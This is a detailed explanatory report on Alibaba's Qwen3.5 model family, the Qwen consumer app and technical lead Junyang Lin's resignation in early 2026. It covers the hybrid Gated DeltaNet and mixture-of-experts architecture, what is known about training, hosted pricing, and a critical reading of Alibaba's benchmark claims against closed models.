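# Qwen3.5 and the Qwen app in the weeks before Junyang Lin left Alibaba (February and March 2026)

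## Qwen, Junyang Lin and the weeks before he left

Qwen is a family of artificial intelligence models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, has developed since 2023. Its core models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to answer questions, write and code; the newer ones also take in images and video. Alibaba lets anyone download most of the models for free, and many developers have. In an August 2026 report, Hugging Face, the website where developers share such models, described Qwen as "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem", according to Fortune (2026).

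Between 16 February and 2 March 2026, the Qwen team released a new generation of models, Qwen3.5, in eight sizes. By one outside count, the consumer app of the same name had reached 203 million monthly users. In the early hours of 4 March in Beijing, the team's technical lead, Junyang Lin, wrote on X that he was stepping down. Lin did not run the app, which had different managers in a different part of Alibaba. This is easy to miss because the models and the app share a name, and because a short Reuters report, *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (Pan and Chen, 2026), covers both the resignation and the user count.

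### Models, cloud service and app

Alibaba launched the models in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name from which "Qwen" comes. For almost three years it used "Tongyi", "Qianwen" and "Qwen" in overlapping ways for models, apps and a laboratory. It clarified the names at the start of March 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that "Qwen" would be the English name for all the large models, that the research unit would remain Tongyi Lab, and that the Qwen app would be the main consumer product.

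Developers can get the files for Qwen's downloadable models from Hugging Face or ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent, and run them on whatever machines they have available. Alibaba charges nothing for this and can see little of what developers do with the models afterwards.

The paid service, Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, is for customers who want Alibaba to run the models for them. Their software sends text to Alibaba's servers through an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and they pay for what they use. Some Qwen models are available only this way. Even for the February flagship, the distinction between the hosted and downloadable versions is unclear. In its launch statement, Alibaba (2026) gave "Qwen3.5-Plus" as another name for the downloadable model. On the model card, the documentation page that accompanies the files, the Qwen team described Plus as the hosted version,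 with built-in tools and room for a million tokens of text at a time by default. In *Qwen3.5*, a note written the day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted two models, one open and one proprietary. His reading is more useful because results from the hosted version, with its extra tools, may not carry over to the free files.

The app is a free assistant for the general public in China, available on phones, the web and PCs, according to Fu's launch article for Alibaba's news site Alizila. *Alibaba launches new app to take OpenAI* (Fan, 2025) noted that it was an upgraded and renamed version of an earlier app, Tongyi. The first version dated from April 2023, and a former team member quoted in KrASIA's *Alibaba’s Qwen app marks its latest bid to unify AI efforts* said it was run in a "laidback" way because the laboratory cared about training models and used the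 app to show them off. In the third quarter of 2025 it still had only 3.06 million monthly users, according to *月活从306万到1.58亿*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet DoNews on the app's first year under its new name. Days before the overhaul, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Preps Big Revamp of Flagship AI App to Rival ChatGPT* (2025) described it as a step towards catching rivals and eventually making money from individual users. Alibaba (2025) reported 10 million downloads in the relaunched app's first week and planned to add shopping, food delivery, maps and travel booking.

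The app runs on Qwen models, so its success depends partly on them, but its users barely overlap with the people who download the models. A customer who orders tea through the app adds to its user count, while a programmer in another country who runs the free model files adds to the downloads on Hugging Face.

Alibaba also divided responsibility for the app and the models. On 9 December 2025 it merged two units into a consumer business group for Qwen under a vice president, Wu Jia, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026). Wu, whose group ran the app, had earlier run user operations at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The models came from Tongyi Lab, which included Lin's team and answered to Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Pan and Chen called Lin the head of a Qwen "division", but City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's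 Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026) more accurately described him as technical leader of the model team.

### What a name like 397B-A17B means

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It computes each new token using its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of them. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for that token.

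In the name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 3.5 is the generation, 397B is the total number of parameters (397 billion), and A17B is the number active for each token (about 17 billion). The active share is roughly 4 per cent, which The Decoder pointed out is small even for a mixture of experts. Models with a single parameter count in their names, such as Qwen3.5-9B, are dense.

The active count roughly indicates how much arithmetic each token requires. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be used for the next token. Willison put the flagship's download at 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter, which is too large to run on a laptop. An edition of the model card for Dell customers lists a server with Nvidia H200 chips as the compatible hardware. At the same two bytes per parameter, the 9B model comes to about 18 gigabytes. The Qwen team's release log on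 GitHub, a site for sharing code, also includes a dense 27B model in the same generation. It is about a fifteenth of the flagship's size but uses more parameters for each token.

"Weights" roughly means parameters, and a model has open weights when anyone can download them and run it. Alibaba and much of the press call such models "open source", which implies that more has been released. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and much of the training code. The European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B* entry describes a typical case, a Qwen model from March 2025. Its weights were on Hugging Face, but the training code was sparse and Alibaba had not documented the data. Outsiders could therefore use, alter and test the model, but they could not rebuild it or check what it had learned from.

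The Qwen3.5 open models use the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a work without payment if they keep the legal notices. People can use a closed model only through its owner's app or paid interface. Most of the leading American models are closed, and so was Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's previous-generation model with more than a trillion parameters.

### Scores and user counts

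Claims about how good a model is usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers or outside testers use to score and compare models. A developer that publishes its own scores also chooses the tests, the rivals and the settings, and a reader who sees only the finished table will miss these choices. The choices don't necessarily favor the developer's own models. For example, on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the Qwen team used one fixed prompt for its own models but gave each competitor the better of two scores, according to its card for the 9B model. Outside testers run models under their own conditions. One of them, Artificial Analysis, combines a range of tests into a single Intelligence Index (*Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026). It revises the index from time to time, so scores are comparable only within one version.

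The usual measures of app use are monthly active users (MAU) and daily active users (DAU), which count the people, accounts or devices that used the product at least once in the month or the day. Somebody who opened the Qwen app once for a holiday offer counts as a monthly user, just like somebody who uses it every morning. The daily figure is harder to inflate this way, and it was much lower. TechNode cited 73.52 million daily users from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that estimates app use from outside the companies.

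AICPB, the tracker behind the 203 million, is also Chinese and also works from outside Alibaba. Its numbers can differ greatly from the company's. In mid-January 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the app had passed 100 million monthly users. Pan and Chen gave AICPB's January figure for the mobile app as 31.05 million. According to Caixin, the larger number included PCs as well as phones, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

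### Junyang Lin

*Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) gives Lin's year of birth as 1993. He studied English as an undergraduate and then linguistics at Peking University, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), a portrait from the week after his resignation. He joined Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, in 2019. AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*, a conference biography, includes among his early work there KOBE, a system that wrote personalised product descriptions for Taobao. He later helped develop M6, a very large model for its day, and OFA, a single model for many tasks involving text and images. Underline's *Junyang Lin*, a shorter biography from his DAMO years, mentions both.

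Late in 2022 Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud and formed Tongyi Lab from them. Caixin says Lin headed the Qwen project from that point, before the models launched in April 2023. KrASIA also dates his leadership to 2022, but says he took over after Zhou Chang, the previous technical head, left. According to Caixin, however, Zhou left for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2024. Perhaps Lin worked under or beside him for the first year or so and led alone afterwards, though neither outlet says so. It seems safe to say that Lin was on Qwen from its public beginning in 2023 and was its technical lead well before 2026. In 2025, when he was 32, Alibaba promoted him to P10, one of its highest technical ranks.

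Lin was also the person developers outside China heard from. He posted in English on X as Justin Lin, and his posts could make the news. Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) reported one of them. On his GitHub profile, he called himself the team's "core maintainer", a modest title that programmers use for whoever keeps a shared project going.

Lin's role in Qwen's openness is harder to settle. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, thought him "key to releasing their open weight models from 2024 onwards". According to KrASIA, former members of Alibaba's model team credited several leaders, including Zhou Chang and Lin, with the early commitment to openness. Insiders told Caixin that Zhou Jingren had set the open-source strategy. These accounts could all be true if Zhou Jingren made the decision and Lin argued for it and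 then got the models released. But the insiders were speaking just after Lin had left, when people who stayed at Alibaba had some reason to play down how much had depended on him.

### From the app's launch to the resignation

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Alibaba opens the public beta of the Qwen app | Alibaba |
| 9 December 2025 | Alibaba forms Wu Jia's consumer group | Caixin |
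| 6 February 2026 | The app's Lunar New Year campaign begins, with a budget of 3 billion yuan | DoNews |
| 16 February | The Qwen team releases the flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen |
| 24 February | Medium models follow: 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B | Qwen |
| 2 March | Small models follow: 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B | Qwen |
| 3 March | Lin hands in his resignation | TechNode |
| 4 March, early hours in Beijing (still 3 March in the United States) | Lin announces on X that he is stepping down | Caixin |
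| 4 March | Reuters reports the resignation along with AICPB's figure of 203 million monthly users for February | Pan and Chen |

Lin's post came sixteen days after the flagship's release and two days after that of the Small models. TechNode (2026), drawing on the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that Tongyi Lab was being reorganised at the time.

The release dates are undisputed, but most claims about Qwen's quality and popularity when Lin left came from an interested party. Alibaba itself described the flagship as "rivaling leading frontier models", and it had the most to gain from a large number of app users. The claims about quality are easier to check, because anyone with the hardware can download Qwen3.5 and test it, and several outsiders did so within days. The app's usage records belong to Alibaba, so trackers such as AICPB and QuestMobile can only estimate its usage.

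## How Qwen3.5-397B-A17B works

The Qwen team designed Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to use little compute for its size, especially on long inputs. Gated DeltaNet mostly replaces attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier text, and its compute per token does not rise with the length of the text. The mixture of experts leaves most of the parameters unused for any one token. In *Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore*, a comparison of that winter's Chinese models, Maxime Labonne (2026) traced this combination to Qwen3-Next, a Qwen model from September 2025, and called Qwen3.5 its "production-scale validation".

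### Why ordinary attention becomes expensive

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In the attention part of a layer, it computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with every earlier token's key, turns the matches into percentages, and adds up the values weighted by those percentages. If a contract gives a deadline on page 2 and a question about it comes on page 300, a query from the question can match a key from the deadline directly, however far back it is.

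The drawback is that the model has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text doubles the work for its last token and roughly quadruples the work for the whole text. Several units in a layer, called attention heads, make these comparisons in parallel. At 262,144 tokens, the longest input the flagship accepts without adjustment, a single head would make about 34 billion comparisons. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the KV cache, and read them again for every token it writes.

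Linear attention avoids the growing cache. Each head keeps one matrix, S, of fixed size. For every token, the head multiplies the value by the key to get a matrix the same size as S, then adds it to S. To look something up, the head multiplies S by the query. The work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

But nothing ever leaves S, so old and new contents overlap. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, pointed out that the matrix can hold only a limited number of fully separate key-value pairs, and that "memory collisions" become inevitable in longer texts. Qwen uses their remedy, Gated DeltaNet.

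### Gated DeltaNet

With each token, a Gated DeltaNet head changes its memory according to this rule:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

- Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before the current token, and Sₜ is the memory after it.
- kₜ is the token's key, a column of numbers scaled to length one, and vₜ is its value. The raised T turns a column into a row.
- βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the new value replaces the old one stored under the same key.
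- αₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the older contents survives.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix unchanged in multiplication.

The model computes αₜ and βₜ for each token. The bracket removes a share βₜ of what S stores under the key kₜ. The factor αₜ shrinks everything that remains, and the last term writes in the new value. When αₜ is 1, the update adds βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ to Sₜ₋₁. The head reads the value already stored under this key and writes only a correction, which is the "delta" in the name.

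Suppose an early sentence describes a red door and a white window, and a later one mentions that somebody has painted the door green. Let the key a = (1, 0) stand for the door's colour and b = (0, 1) for the window's. Let red be (3, 1), white (0, 2) and green (5, 4). Real keys and values have no such tidy meanings, but the arithmetic is the same. After the first sentence, S has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the later sentence can change it in several ways:

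| Rule for the later sentence | Rows of S afterwards | Door (read with a) | Window (read with b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | (8, 0), (5, 2) | (8, 5) | (0, 2) |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 1, β = 1 | (5, 0), (4, 2) | (5, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 1, β = 0.5 | (4, 0), (2.5, 2) | (4, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 0.9, β = 1 | (5, 0), (4, 1.8) | (5, 4) | (0, 1.8) |

Plain linear attention returns the sum of red and green, which is neither colour. When α and β are both 1, I − aaᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying S by it sets the first column, which held the door's colour, to zero, and the last term then puts green in that column. The window stays white. With β at 0.5, the door's value is halfway between red and green, and with α at 0.9, the white stored for the window weakens slightly.

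The overwriting is this clean only because a and b are at right angles, and two dimensions have room for only two such keys. Suppose the head starts from the second row of the table, with α and β at 1, and stores (1, 1) under a third key, (0.6, 0.8). It can look up the new value correctly, but the door's colour now comes back as (3.8, 2.2) instead of (5, 4), and the window's as (−1.6, −0.4) instead of (0, 2). This interference between stored values is called a memory collision. The flagship's keys have 128 dimensions, so a head has room for 128 keys at right angles to one another, while the text may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

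### Sixty layers in fifteen blocks

The Qwen team therefore kept full attention in some layers. According to Qwen's model card, the flagship has 60 layers in 15 blocks. Each block has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, and every layer has its own set of experts. According to the documentation for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, the Gated DeltaNet layers process long inputs efficiently, and the full-attention layers allow accurate recall.

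Only the full-attention layers need a KV cache. In each of them, 32 query heads share two key-value heads of size 256. For every token, the model stores a key and a value for each of the two heads in 15 layers. That is 15 × 2 × 2 × 256 numbers, or 30,720 bytes at two bytes per number. At 262,144 tokens, the cache takes up about 8 gigabytes. If all 60 layers used full attention with the same heads, it would take up about 32 gigabytes.

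In a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a developer posted the output of a memory calculator, and a user, YouJiacheng, noticed that the cache figure was twice what it should be. The calculator had counted every layer as full attention and assumed heads of half the real size. YouJiacheng's own figure, 15 kilobytes per token if each number takes one byte, agrees with the calculation above.

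The Gated DeltaNet layers need a small amount of memory of their own. Each layer has 64 value heads, and each head has a 128 by 128 matrix, so the 45 layers hold about 47 million numbers, which take up about 94 megabytes at two bytes each. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) notes that these layers also keep a short window of recent inputs, and that neither the matrices nor the window grows as the text gets longer.

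The server saves 24 gigabytes on each full-length conversation, because each needs its own cache, while it loads the 807 gigabytes of weights only once. Twenty such conversations would need about 160 gigabytes of cache instead of 640. Memory use still rises with length because 15 layers use full attention, but it rises about a quarter as fast as it would if every layer did.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models, calls the three-to-one ratio a "sweet spot" that three teams reached independently through experiments. At one to one, the model uses memory for cache it does not need, and at seven to one it loses recall.

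### What a fixed-size memory loses

Yang and colleagues tested Gated DeltaNet without full attention in a model of 1.3 billion parameters. They hid a number in a long text and asked the model for it. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time at about 2,000 tokens, 92.2 per cent at 4,000 and 29.6 per cent at 8,000. When they hid a long random identifier instead, accuracy was 27.6 per cent at 4,000. Mamba2, an earlier linear design, did worse on both tests at those longer lengths.

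In Qwen3.5, full attention seems to make up for this. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with the same kind of layers. After the model read a text, the researchers deleted either its KV cache or its fixed-size Gated DeltaNet memory, then asked about the text. The model could still look up an entry in a short dictionary 98 per cent of the time with only the cache, but never with only the Gated DeltaNet memory.

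The result was the reverse for instructions about how to answer. If the text contained an instruction to answer only in French, the model with just the cache could name French as the required language but replied in English. With just the fixed-size memory, it usually replied in French. It also tended to report that "sleep" was in a list that contained "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep". The fixed-size memory apparently keeps the gist of a text but loses the exact items.

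Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that did not occur in training, which might account for some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one text with the fixed-size memory from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the model used the fact from the first text and the language of the second. This is better evidence than the deletions that the cache holds the fact and the fixed-size memory holds the language, because both halves were intact.

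Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, showed that the Gated DeltaNet layers nevertheless take part in exact lookup. They gave Qwen3.5-9B two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, then copied the output of the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before a particular full-attention layer from the first prompt into the second. In 97 to 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. These layers had built the query that the full-attention layer used. The two studies are compatible, since a layer can help to form a query without being able to store the answer.

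*What Broke & Why* calls the linear layers the "backbone" because removing them multiplies perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing full attention multiplies it by about 82. Much of that damage may come from the first few layers. When Zeng and colleagues switched off Gated DeltaNet in only the first three layers of the 9B model, perplexity rose from 10.6 to 1,059. A simple substitute that handled each token separately brought it back down to 44.7. So the model works very badly with nothing in that position, but something much simpler than Gated DeltaNet could prevent most of the damage.

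If exact recall depends on the full-attention layers, shrinking the memory of the Gated DeltaNet layers should do it little harm. Consistent with this, *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) reports that halving this memory left Qwen3.5-9B's retrieval from long texts intact but degraded a model that had only Gated DeltaNet layers.

In one comparison, a hybrid model was about as good at finding hidden items in text as a model with full attention throughout. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the medium-sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a hybrid, with the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no linear layers. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 99.6 per cent against 97.6 in English, and 93.8 against 92.0 across ten other languages. It did worse only at 8,000 tokens in the other languages, where it scored 96.9 against 98.2. The memory saving was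 much clearer. On one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, the hybrid completed 25 of 40 evaluations at 128,000 tokens, while the older model completed one.

The hybrid's better scores suggest that any loss on simple lookups is small enough for other improvements to outweigh it. They are not evidence that hybrid attention retrieves better, because, as Bandarkar and colleagues point out, the hybrid was also nine months newer and somewhat larger. All these experiments used Qwen3.5 models smaller than the flagship. Zeng and colleagues found that the larger models they tested built queries over more layers, so the details may differ again in the flagship.

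In Gated DeltaNet, the single number β controls both how much of the old value the head erases and how much of the new one it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), a proposed successor, uses a separate set of controls for each. It did better overall in models of 1.3 billion parameters, most clearly when the model had to pick one item out of several similar ones in a long text. Hatamizadeh and Kautz had also worked on the original Gated DeltaNet.

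### The experts

Each layer has 512 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. After the attention step, a small network called the router scores the 512, and the ten with the highest scores process the token along with the shared one. The layer combines their outputs, and the next layer selects from its own 512. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and any division of labour among them develops during training.

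The dimensions on the model card are enough to check the two numbers in the model's name. Each token travels between layers as a list of 4,096 numbers, and each expert has an inner width of 1,024. Assuming the usual design, in which an expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 1,024, it has about 12.6 million parameters. Multiplying by 512 experts and 60 layers gives 386.5 billion. The published head counts and vocabulary size allow similar estimates for the other large parts:

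| Part of the model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 386.5 | 7.5 |
| Shared experts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet and full attention | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 396.2 | 17.2 |

The routed experts hold about 97 per cent of the 397 billion parameters. The image-processing part and the routers presumably account for most of the rest. But the routed experts supply only about half of the 17 billion active parameters, because for each token the model uses ten of the 512 experts in each layer and nearly all of its other parameters.

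### Training

Alibaba has described the training in outline. In the Qwen3 generation, separate models handled text and images. For Qwen3.5, the team trained one model on both from the start, an approach it calls "early fusion". Alibaba put the training material at "trillions" of tokens across text, images and video. *Towards Native Multimodal Agents*, the launch post (Qwen team, 2026), describes training that scaled "to tens of trillions of tokens". The team also enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 tokens to 250,000. By its measure, this makes converting text to tokens and back 10 to 60 per cent more efficient for most languages.

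The team did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and kept 16-bit numbers for the layers where rounding errors would matter most. It reported that this roughly halved the memory needed for intermediate results and made training more than 10 per cent faster. According to the same post, training on images and video as well as text was almost as fast as training on text alone.

The Qwen team claimed that the model from this first stage matched the base version of the much larger Qwen3-Max, but its table of base-model scores does not include Qwen3-Max, so readers cannot check the claim there.

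The next stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks took place in agent environments, which are simulated settings where the model has to use tools over several steps. The team attributed most of the improvement over Qwen3 at this stage to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The team's system generated attempts on some machines while others updated the model, so neither had to wait. The team reported that this and related measures made the process three to five times faster, but did not say what baseline it used.

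The scale of this effort is hard to determine because neither the model card nor the launch post gives the number of different tasks the model practised on. The model card mentions "million-agent environments", while the launch post describes the system's capacity, saying it can accommodate "million-scale agent scaffolds and environments". Labonne called the details "sparse" the day after the launch.

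Neither document gives the sources or proportions of the training data, the cost of training, the hardware, or how the team scored attempts in the agent environments. In the launch post, the team promised more results in an "upcoming technical report". As of October 2026, no formal report on Qwen3.5 had come out, according to the model's page by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), published in November, cites a technical report for Qwen3 but only the launch post for Qwen3.5. The team did publish a report on a related model in April, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

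Because of this gap, Bandarkar and colleagues had to list the relationship between the training of their two Qwen models as "unknown", which is one reason their comparison could not isolate the effect of hybrid attention. They could make a much cleaner comparison with the OLMo models, because the developers had trained a hybrid and a non-hybrid version on the same data. The hybrid did slightly better.

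### Speed and hardware

The Qwen team reported the efficiency gain as decoding throughput, the rate at which a system generates tokens. It said the flagship's throughput was 8.6 times that of Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context, and 19 times with 256,000 tokens. The reported figures were 3.5 and 7.2 times when compared with Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from the previous generation.

The older open model uses 22 billion parameters per token and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 17 billion, a difference that would explain a gain of only about 1.3 times. Most of the gain must come from elsewhere, and more efficient attention is the most likely cause because the gain doubles as the context gets longer. But the launch post does not give the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests behind these ratios, and it compares the model only with Alibaba's own models.

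The deployment guide for vLLM, another program for running models on servers, provides a partial check on Alibaba's speed claims. On a single AMD processor, a compressed version of the flagship wrote 119 tokens per second after a prompt of about 200 tokens and 117 after one of about 30,000. With a different attention routine, its speed fell from 116 tokens per second after the short prompt to 19 after the long one. The model can therefore stay fast on long inputs, but poor software can make it much slower. These tests do not confirm Alibaba's ratios, because they stopped far short of 256,000 tokens and did not include the older models.

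The team trained the flagship to predict more than one token at a time, so it can also guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses. In the vLLM tests, this and a more compact cache raised the speed to 219 tokens per second on short prompts and 188 on the longest. According to the guide, total output drops when many people use the server at once. *What Broke & Why* concludes that guessing ahead "falls flat" on this kind of hybrid, so the benefit probably depends heavily on the setup.

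Running the model takes expensive equipment. Qwen's example commands spread it over eight graphics processors. The vLLM guide lists eight Nvidia H200s running an official 8-bit edition as one of the configurations its developers have verified. AMD's 4-bit edition takes 239 gigabytes and fits on one of the company's 288-gigabyte processors. Willison found compressed versions by Unsloth, which adapts models for smaller machines, ranging from 94.2 to 462 gigabytes. Even the smallest is too big for an ordinary PC's memory, and heavy compression generally reduces accuracy.

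### Price and the hosted version

Most customers would therefore pay Alibaba to run the model as Qwen3.5-Plus. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) reported a launch price of 0.8 yuan ($0.12) per million tokens, about one-eighteenth the price of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

That was the lowest of several prices. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-plus* page lists mainland Chinese prices of 0.8 yuan for input and 4.8 yuan for output in requests of up to 128,000 tokens. For requests above 256,000 tokens, input costs 4 yuan and output 24 yuan. The output price matters a good deal because the model writes out its reasoning by default. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, dated the day of the launch, gives a higher input price of $0.40 for the international service. If $0.12 was an eighteenth of Google's price, international customers were paying about a fifth of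 what Google charged.

The same list allows a comparison with Qwen3-Max on the international service:

| Length of request (tokens) | Qwen3.5-Plus, input / output per million tokens | Qwen3-Max, input / output per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 | $0.40 / $2.40 | $1.20 / $6 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | $0.40 / $2.40 | $2.40 / $12 |
| 128,000 to about 250,000 | $0.40 / $2.40 | $3 / $15 |
| About 256,000 to a million | $1.20 / $7.20 | Not available |

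Input to the new model cost a third as much for short requests, and less than a seventh as much for the longest requests that both models accept. The widening gap is consistent with the speed claims being roughly right, although Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for these prices. The saving over the previous Qwen-Plus was less clear. Input cost the same for requests of up to 256,000 tokens. Output with reasoning fell from $4 to $2.40, but output without reasoning doubled from $1.20 to $2.40.

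In a comment that Willison quoted, Junyang Lin said the built-in tools in Plus are web search and a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs. Plus also gives paying customers a million-token context, but anyone running the open weights can extend the context to about 1.01 million tokens by rescaling how the model encodes token positions. The model card warns that this may harm performance on shorter texts. The search and code tools are harder to replace, since users of the downloaded model have to connect their own.

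The card calls Plus the version "corresponding to" the open model, so it is unclear whether the weights are identical. Alibaba Cloud has since added a Plus snapshot dated 20 April 2026, which it describes as faster and substantially better at coding as an agent. It sells the snapshot under a separate name, and "qwen3.5-plus" still refers to the February version.

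## Was the flagship comparable to leading closed models?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B came close to the three closed models that Alibaba compared it with. On Alibaba's own tests, it was usually a little behind on text and often ahead on images. Artificial Analysis scored it three to six points below those three models and eight points below Claude Opus 4.6, a newer closed model that Alibaba left out of the comparison. "Comparable" is therefore fair for many tasks when the flagship is measured against the closed models of late 2025, but too generous when it is measured against the best model available on 16 February 2026.

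### The claim and how the press repeated it

In its launch statement, Alibaba described the flagship as "rivaling leading frontier models in both versatility and performance". Frontier models are the most capable models of the moment. Alibaba also said the flagship matched its much larger Qwen3-Max. As evidence, the Qwen team's launch post listed the flagship's scores next to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

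Some press coverage suggested that Qwen3.5 beat leading American models, rather than just rivaling them. The Reuters reporter Baptista wrote in *Alibaba unveils new Qwen3.5 model for ‘agentic AI era’* that the published benchmarks showed Qwen3.5 outperforming the three American models. Arise News, a Nigerian broadcaster, ran a headline about Alibaba claiming to outperform US rivals, without mentioning that this was true only of some tests. The business technology site Verdict limited the claim to "select measures" and noted that the results were Alibaba's own. The Decoder gave the most accurate summary, reporting that the model set records on some benchmarks and fell short on others.

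### Alibaba's scores on text

The launch post has scores for 40 language tests, including tests of coding, web search and the use of other software tools. Ranked against the three closed models, Qwen3.5 came first on five tests, second on six, third on 18 and last on 11.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | Qwen3.5 first | Qwen3.5 last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 3 | 2 | 0 |
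| Long texts | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Science and expert questions | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Mathematics contests and programming problems | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Using tools | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Multilingual tasks | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Coding as an agent | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 5 | 11 |

Its clearest strength was following instructions. On IFBench, which checks whether an answer obeys precise requirements, it scored 76.5 and the runner-up, GPT-5.2, scored 75.4. On MultiChallenge, which tests conversations over several turns, it led Gemini 3 Pro by 3.4 points. Its other three wins were on the multilingual test NOVA-63 and two tests that involve searching the web.

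The flagship was weaker at competition mathematics and coding. GPT-5.2 beat it on all four mathematics contests, by 4.6 to 7.3 points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 83.6, while the closed models scored between 84.8 and 90.7. It also came last on Terminal-Bench 2, in which a model works on tasks using the command line.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by specialists in many fields, Qwen3.5 scored 28.7 without tools, below all three closed models (30.8 to 37.5). With tools, it scored 48.3 and beat them all. Its score rose by almost 20 points, and theirs by 8 to 13. Qwen3.5 seems to have known or worked out less by itself than the closed models, but to have made good use of what it could look up.

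Counting wins makes the model look further behind than it was, because many of the losses were small. A simple average of the 40 scores is 71.6 for Qwen3.5, and the closed models are all within a point of it:

| Closed model | Average of 40 language scores | Language tests on which Qwen3.5 scored higher | Vision tests on which Qwen3.5 scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3 | 15 of 40 | 25 of 34 |
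| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 13 of 40 | 33 of 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 17 of 40 | 19 of 34 |

These averages, which weight every test equally, are the best support in Alibaba's own results for its claim. They are rather fragile, because a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones. Opus 4.5 scored higher than Qwen3.5 on 27 of the 40 tests but led by only 0.2 points on average. Qwen3.5 made up most of the difference on IFBench and MultiChallenge, where it led by 18.5 and 13.4 points. Without those two tests, Opus 4.5's average lead would be about one point.

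The claim to match Qwen3-Max is better supported. The flagship scored higher than the reasoning version of that model on 28 of the 40 language tests, lower on nine and the same on three. But it scored lower on all five tests based on mathematics contests and programming problems, so the older and larger model was still better at the kind of work people most often use a reasoning mode for.

### Alibaba's scores on images and video

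The Qwen team published scores for all three closed models on 34 vision tests. Qwen3.5 came first on 17 of them, tied with Gemini 3 Pro for first on one, and came last on one. It did particularly well at mathematics problems with pictures and at reading text in images. On OCRBench, which tests text recognition, it scored 93.1 to Gemini 3 Pro's 90.4. It did less well on video, where it came first on only one of seven tests.

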